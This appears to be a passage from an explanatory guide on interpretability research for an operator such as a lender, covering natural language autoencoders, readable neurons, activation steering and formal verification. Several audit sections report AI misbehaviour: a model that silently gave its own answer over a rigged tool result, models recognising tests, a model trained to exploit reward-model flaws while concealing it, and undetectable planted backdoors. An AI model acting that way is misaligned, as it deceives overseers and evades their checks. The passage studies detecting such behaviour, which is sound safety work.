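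Training has two stages. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and describe what a model might be processing at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. In the second stage, the verbalizer wrote new explanations, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for those that best helped the reconstructor recover h. The reconstructor trained on the same explanations, and a penalty discouraged the verbalizer from drifting into unreadable text.

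The loss depends only on how one activation compares with another, so the explanation between them doesn't have to be true. If the verbalizer wrote "Portuguese" whenever the activation represented Spanish, and the reconstructor learned to decode it as Spanish, the loss would be just as low. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes hidden in the wording by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence against such codes, but these tests would not detect a consistent swap of one language for another.

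Researchers outside Anthropic trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and started one of them from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. That NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, almost the same as the normal one's 0.70, but under 1% of its claims about the input were true. For the normal NLA, 7.6% of claims were true, down from 21% before reinforcement learning. Training did remove some errors. When the researchers added the same irrelevant sentence to every starting description, it soon disappeared from the explanations. They used little data and a much weaker model than Anthropic's, so the rates may not apply to Anthropic's NLAs, but the result confirms that a high FVE does not make an explanation trustworthy.

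### Unexpected replies in Russian

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to messages written entirely in English. One message that got a Russian reply mentioned vodka, but the word did not seem to be the trigger. NLA explanations referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

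Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five conversations, each of which had switched to a different language. In each, the explanations mentioned the eventual language long before the reply and hardly mentioned any others. This suggested that the model was guessing the user's native language from faint clues. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

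This is the most convincing of the audit cases because the data search confirmed a specific prediction with evidence from outside the NLA. Retraining the model without those examples would have tested the cause more directly.

### A misreported tool result

In another test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later relied on that answer.

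The researchers checked this with an attribution graph. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model processed the problem, and they influenced the final answer more strongly than the tool's result. The explanations had also mentioned deception, but only where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had detected the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. The graph supports their account of where the number came from but does not show whether the model was being deceptive.

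### Measuring whether a model recognises tests

To look for evaluation awareness, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and generated an explanation for each token's activation. A second model looked for statements that the situation was a test. One explanation, from a scenario in which the model could blackmail an engineer, read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". A response counted as aware if any of its 50 explanations contained such a statement. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) and the technical paper give these results:

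| Source of the responses | Share with signs of awareness |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal Claude Code sessions | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | Under 1% |

During the destructive-coding trials, the model never wrote that it was being tested. Both flagged Claude Code sessions were about designing evaluations.

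Because there is no independent record of what the model represented to compare with these percentages, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. Adding a steering vector for "this is a test" raised the measure, and subtracting the vector lowered it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts from 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests, and the measure fell or stayed the same in every case. This is reasonable evidence that the method detects something related to test recognition.

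The percentages themselves are less reliable. If each explanation had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, checking 50 per response would wrongly flag about 5% of responses. The method can also miss real cases. In the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model had openly expressed, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. The lender could use such figures to compare two versions of a test, but not to conclude that a model recognised exactly 26% of the problems or behaved differently on those problems.

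### Searching for a hidden motive

The SAE features did not reveal the model's hidden motive, which was to please a reward model (the model that scores replies during training). Anthropic had taught a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 about invented flaws in reward models and trained it to exploit those flaws without admitting it. AI agents with NLAs uncovered this motive in 12–15% of attempts without seeing the training data. Agents without NLAs succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading activations.

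This is a clear improvement, but the agents still failed to find the hidden motive at least 85% of the time, even though the model certainly had one. When an NLA read a later layer, its output included some of the model's odd habits but never the motive. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive. Training data were a better source when the agents could search the right part. Agents given only the first stage of the data often found the planted documents almost immediately, and NLAs did not help them further.

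### Errors, edits and cost

NLA explanations often make false claims about the text the model has just read. When the Opus 4.6 NLA read a passage about Korean historical records, for example, it named a source that the passage did not mention. Broad claims are more reliable. About 64% of this NLA's claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of its claims about names and 24% of those about other details. A claim is also more likely to be true if it appears in the explanations for several neighbouring tokens.

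An investigator can catch these errors by rereading the input, but has no comparable text for checking claims about the model's own processing. The verbalizer may also add inferences that the activation does not contain.

Editing an explanation is one way to test it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 usually ends the next line of the couplet with "rabbit". An NLA explanation of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended only about half the time, and some of the new endings were garbled. The explanation had evidently captured something that influenced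 the rhyme, but not the whole plan.

A second edit gives stronger evidence because the changed words did not include the desired output. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and applied the difference, the model gave odd answers more often than it did after a random change. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public API.

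NLAs also take a lot of compute. An NLA writes about 500 tokens to explain each activation, so explaining the activation at every token of a 300-token reply would take 150,000 tokens. Explaining all 2 million of the lender's replies in a year would take 300 billion. Even if the lender ran its own model, it could realistically use an NLA only on selected parts of a few conversations, such as those behind serious complaints.

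### Detecting an error without being able to correct it

Even an accurate reading may not help an operator fix the model. In March 2026, Basu and colleagues, who had found that changing Steerling-8B's concepts did little to correct its mistakes, also tested an ordinary open model, Qwen 2.5 7B. It read 400 descriptions of patients and their messages, 144 of which involved a hazard, and recognised 65 of those hazards. A linear probe on its activations separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.982. The researchers then altered the activations to correct the 79 misses:

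| Change to the activations | Misses corrected, of 79 | Correct detections lost, of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting 20 hazard features from an SAE to their usual level in recognised hazards | 0 | 0 |
| Steering towards recognised hazards, standard strength | 5 | 5 |
| Steering in a random direction, standard strength | 7 | 7 |
| Steering towards recognised hazards, ten times the strength | 19 | 4 |

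The best method left 60 of the 79 errors uncorrected. The sparse autoencoder may have had little chance of working, since Basu and colleagues trained it on only 62,662 tokens. They suggest that later layers can also undo a change made at one layer, because the same information reaches them by other routes.

The gap between what the model's activations contain and what the model does is probably smaller than Basu and colleagues report. They subtract the model's 45% detection rate from the probe's 98.2% AUC to get a gap of 53 percentage points, but detection rate and AUC are different measures. Their keyword-matching software also missed many valid warnings, and a better version raised the model's measured detection rate to 73%.

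Writing style may also have helped the probe. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only who had written each case would have an AUC of about 0.83. The probe's AUC of 0.982 is well above that, so it probably detected hazards too, but this result doesn't show how well it would work on real messages alone. The lender would have the same problem if it trained a fraud probe on invented fraud messages and real customer messages.

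Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate alarm that sends cases to a person, which does not require changing the model. The lender could do this for customers in financial difficulty, but the same calculation about false alarms would apply.

### Testing what a reading suggests

An operator should use internal readings to form hypotheses, then confirm them by intervention, data or behaviour. If the lender ran its own open-weight model, it might proceed like this:

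| Internal reading | Hypothesis | Test |
|---|---|---|
| NLA explanations mention the customer's nationality before a reply about payment holidays | The assistant gives immigrants less information | Repeat the earlier paired-message test on payment holidays |
| A probe for guessing raises alarms on replies about late fees | The assistant invents the fee | Compare the fees in those replies with the current price list |
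| An SAE feature labelled "sales pitch" is active when customers report hardship | The lender's fine-tuning data taught the assistant to sell to them | Search the data for such replies, then retrain without them |
| An attribution graph links a quoted fee to an example in the system prompt | The assistant copies the fee from the example | Change the fee in the example and see whether the reply changes |

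An intervention on the activations also needs to be compared with a random one. In a test by Basu and colleagues, a standard steering vector produced five corrections, but a random direction produced seven. Without that comparison, they might have credited the vector with the five corrections.

If a system card reports that activations showed no sign of deception, the lender should ask its supplier for evidence that the method can detect deception in a model known to deceive. If the supplier cannot provide any, the lender should record the claim as unconfirmed and leave it out of its assurances to customers and regulators.

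## How much of a model's mechanism is understood

A researcher who says that they understand part of a model may mean that they can name what one part responds to, explain how the model produces one behaviour, or show that a behaviour never occurs. These claims need different evidence, as the lender's assistant illustrates:

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a part | "This neuron responds to late fees" | The description predicts when the neuron fires in new text, including text about other kinds of fee |
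| Explaining a behaviour | "The assistant copies the fee from an example in its prompt" | Altering the parts named in the explanation changes the reply as predicted, on new messages too |
| Ruling out a behaviour | "The assistant never quotes a fee that is not on the price list" | An argument that covers every possible message |

Labelling individual neurons is not enough to explain a model's behaviour. If one neuron responds to missed payments and another to long-standing customers, the next layer might add the two signals, subtract one from the other or ignore both. Explaining one behaviour also does not rule out others. An assistant that usually copies the fee from an example might sometimes invent one through a different mechanism.

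Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose that explanations in this field should be about the model itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace causes step by step and be falsifiable. An unfalsifiable account, which would fit any reply the model could give, doesn't help predict the next one.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

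Researchers first tried to interpret networks one neuron at a time. In a language model, "neuron" usually means a unit in one of the blocks that process each token separately, between the attention steps. Many neurons seemed polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

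The leading explanation was superposition. For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three concepts by giving each one a direction, 120 degrees apart:

fees = (1, 0), fraud = (−0.5, 0.87), travel = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a concept, the next layer multiplies the two activations by the two numbers for that concept and adds the results. A message about fees alone gives a reading of 1 for fees and −0.5 for each of the others, and the layer can treat negative readings as zero. A message about both fees and fraud gives each a reading of only 0.5, so the arrangement works well if the concepts rarely occur together. But the second neuron is strongly positive for fraud and strongly negative for travel, which are unrelated.

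If networks work like this, which concepts share a neuron is largely arbitrary, so a list of what each neuron responds to reveals little. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which try to separate the concepts. Two results from 2023 supported that decision. Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. An OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

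### The case that neurons are readable after all

In an informal essay from October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. He started the OpenAI project, helped find the original examples of superposition in InceptionV1, and now works at Goodfire, the company behind Rakuten's sidecar.

Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer. In the new version, he judged 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several specialised ones. They did not combine unrelated things, although superposition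 predicts that they would. He concludes that faults in the old architecture, made worse by weak tools, caused most of the apparent disorder.

This is good evidence about InceptionV1, because size and data stayed the same. Language models are a different kind of network, and the evidence about them is less complete. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

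His alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and comes to detect neighbouring ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it had combined unrelated patterns.

Cammarata warns against relying on the exact percentages, because they depend on how many weak activations the researcher includes and on what the researcher treats as a single job. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When he examined some small samples of neurons more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures.

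The Titanic neuron also shows why such judgements need independent tests. An automated tool listed some of the neuron's activations as unrelated. A closer look then showed that the neuron was often predicting the word "boat". That explanation is plausible, but a researcher who keeps looking can find a connection between almost any two subjects. It is safer to write the description first and then check it on new text.

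### Testing the descriptions

Cammarata and four colleagues ran such tests on another open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them, then gave the descriptions to a second model. Using only a neuron's description, that model could distinguish passages that would make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection.

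Random text is an easy test of a neuron's description. A neuron for Colorado does not respond to most random passages, so even a vague description such as "American places" might score well. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. Tigges and colleagues describe a Colorado neuron that occasionally responds to tornadoes, and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

They also switched neurons off and replaced the missing activations with values predicted from the descriptions. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired, but only for strong activations. This result is better evidence than the 95%, because the descriptions had to be accurate enough for the rest of the model to use the predicted values. But the test covers descriptions of individual neurons, and someone who has them may still be unable to predict what the model will write.

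The number of neurons involved is another difficulty. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's experts raised its loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Within each family of models without expert routing, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number:

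| Family | Smallest and largest model, in weights | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

If 3% of the 187,000 neurons in the Qwen3 row were still unexplained, that would be about 5,600 neurons for a single token. The other 181,400 would have descriptions, but nobody could read them all and work out the next word. These measurements do not test the 90% estimate, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

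Other recent work supports the return to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations built from neurons can be as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model was active for both a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and the author of the fourth Gospel (John). In both cases, it made the word "John" more likely. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

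*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports contrary evidence from AlexNet, an older image network. In its tests, explanations based on principal components, which are patterns of activity across many neurons, were more complete and easier to understand than those based on single neurons. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet's architecture is even older than InceptionV1's, but someone would need to retrain AlexNet to find out whether that explains the result.

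Readable neurons can be useful even if nobody understands the whole model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped auditors find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. The neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An operator that already has good labels would probably do better with a probe.

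### What the critics dispute

Three researchers thought readers were making too much of Cammarata's essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises their views from an article in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

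Potts has also praised the field. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he called its technical progress incredible and said its success stories were rapidly increasing. His criticism of the essay was fair in October, since Cammarata himself called it a working hypothesis. Three weeks later, Tigges and colleagues published tests that address part of that criticism.

Cammarata's 90% is the share of neurons whose main job he can name, while Hilton's 0.01% is an estimate of how much of the model's workings anyone understands. Both figures can be right, just as someone could know the job of every employee at a bank and still be unable to explain why the bank refused a particular loan. Cammarata concedes that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that researchers still do not know how much combinations of neurons matter.

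### Pragmatic and ambitious research

Researchers also disagree about whether to aim for a full explanation of how models work. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had pursued that aim, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, December 2025) describes how the team moved during 2025 from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. The team now measures success on practical tasks, which help researchers notice when an elegant explanation is useless. It changed direction because it was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own, and because existing methods worked poorly on the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models, long reasoning and many steps.

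The builders of the Gemini probes, for example, could measure missed attacks and false alarms without knowing how the model represents a cyberattack. Operators can use such probes now, but cannot use them to show that the model will never assist an attack.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in 2025 that developers struggle to rule out behaviours because they do not understand the mechanisms that would produce them. Paul Christiano argues for a more ambitious programme in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He points out that anyone can give GPT-5.6 a set of random mathematics problems and count how many it solves, but nobody can calculate its success rate from how the model works. Without an explanation of how the model solves the problems, nobody knows which changes to them would make it fail.

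Christiano's plan is to find mechanistic explanations of how a model behaves in training, use them to predict its behaviour elsewhere, and then train models to avoid the bad behaviour predicted. It depends on two assumptions:

- **Every regularity in a computation has an explanation.** Mathematicians and physicists have usually been able to explain surprising patterns eventually, such as billiard balls that gather on one side of a table. Christiano thinks this is very likely to hold for neural networks too.
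- **Finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour.** Training finds complex behaviours automatically, so a similar search might find explanations for them. Christiano gives this less than even odds.

He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He still considers the attempt worthwhile because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. If the plan fails, he thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. Those odds justify the research, but operators can't count on having such explanations soon.

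### Convincing explanations of random networks

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using an analysis that was common at the time, they found signs of brain activity. They had tested thousands of small regions separately, and a few passed by chance. The signs disappeared when they corrected for the number of tests.

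In "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" (December 2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues argue that similar mistakes are common in research on neural networks. Many methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of trained language models and of control models whose weights they had set at random. A language model labelled the features, and an automated test scored how well the labels predicted when each feature was active. Labels for the random models' features scored about as well as those for the trained models' features.

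The labels may still have been accurate, because a network with random weights passes on information about the words it receives. One of its features may be active whenever the word "late" appears, but this is not evidence that the network has learned anything. A supplier that presents well-labelled features as evidence that a model is understood should therefore report how the same method scores on a network with random weights.

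The choice of text can also mislead. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron in BERT, an early language model, could appear to represent one concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another. If the lender labelled neurons using only complaints, it might give the label "anger" to a neuron that responded to any exclamation mark.

### When several mechanisms fit

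Even a correct prediction may not identify the mechanism. Suppose a small network flags an application for review when exactly one of two records, the credit bureau's and the lender's own, shows a missed payment. It could do so in at least two ways:

| Bureau record | Lender's record | "At least one" minus "both" | "Bureau only" plus "lender only" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
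| Yes | No | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| No | Yes | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The two mechanisms give the same answer for every possible input, so no test of the output can distinguish them. Someone who can alter the activations could switch off the unit that subtracts "both" in the first mechanism, which would then flag an application with two missed payments. The second mechanism has no such unit.

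A larger network might contain both mechanisms and flag an application if either one is triggered. Switching off "bureau only" would then change nothing, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the unit had no function. In another 2025 paper, Méloux and colleagues trained networks on logical functions this simple and listed every candidate explanation. Many different explanations passed the standard tests for the same network.

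Different networks can also learn different methods for the same task. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Slight changes to the architecture or starting weights led to different algorithms, and some networks used several in parallel. An explanation of the lender's model may therefore no longer hold after retraining, even if the new version gives the same answers.

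### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

An explanation is more convincing if it predicts something its author did not already know. Researchers studying the sparse models that OpenAI trained on Python code correctly predicted from a circuit that very long lists would make a model leave out a bracket. Such predictions are rare for large language models, and most tests cover individual features or neurons.

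testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, suggests testing neuron explanations on unfamiliar material, such as invented patterns, gibberish and attempts to get around safety training. An explanation should also predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does. Suppose the lender finds a neuron for brevity that predicts 90% of the replies in which its assistant omits the late fee. If staff can predict 88% by checking whether the customer asked for a short answer, the neuron adds very little.

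Very rare failures are harder to predict because ordinary testing may never produce one. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Hilton and Gabriel Wu tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs in language models with one to four layers. One group of methods searched for inputs likely to trigger the output, and another extrapolated from the model's internal scores. Both did better than random sampling, and searching did best. But these models are tiny, and estimating that an output is very unlikely does not rule it out.

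### What can be proved

For small networks, some behaviours can be ruled out completely. Suppose a network takes two numbers between 0 and 1: x, a customer's debts as a share of a limit, and y, the share of recent payments missed. It calculates

score = max(0, x + y) − max(0, x − y).

The lender wants to prove that the score is never negative. A quick method tracks the range of each part. The first part lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the score lies between −1 and 2. This proves that the score never exceeds 2, but does not prove that it is never negative.

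Checking two cases proves that no customer can have a negative score. If x is at least y, the score is (x + y) − (x − y) = 2y, which is never negative. If x is less than y, the second part is 0 and the score is x + y, which is also never negative.

Each unit of this kind can double the number of cases to check. A network with 300 such units could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Verification software avoids checking most of them individually by ruling out whole groups at once. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used such software on experimental 300-unit networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They proved several safety properties and found an input that violated another.

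Understanding how a model works can shorten a proof of its accuracy. In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved minimum levels of accuracy for small transformers that pick the largest number in a short list. One way to do this is to check every possible list, which requires no understanding of the model but takes a long time. Shorter proofs required more knowledge of how the model worked, and a more accurate account of the mechanism gave a stronger guarantee. But small unexplained errors added up and weakened it.

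A language model has far too many possible inputs for these methods. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens. The lender would also have to state the property mathematically. That is possible for "another missed payment never lowers the score", but nobody has a formula for "the assistant never misleads a customer".

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under stated cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant faults in a model that nobody can find efficiently, even with the weights. Nobody has proved those assumptions, since a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, and a fast enough algorithm for the underlying problems would overturn the result. The result covers only planted faults, so ordinary errors may still be detectable, and people can still check a network small enough to analyse case by case. But a company that buys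 a large model from a supplier it does not trust cannot count on finding every planted fault by inspecting the weights.
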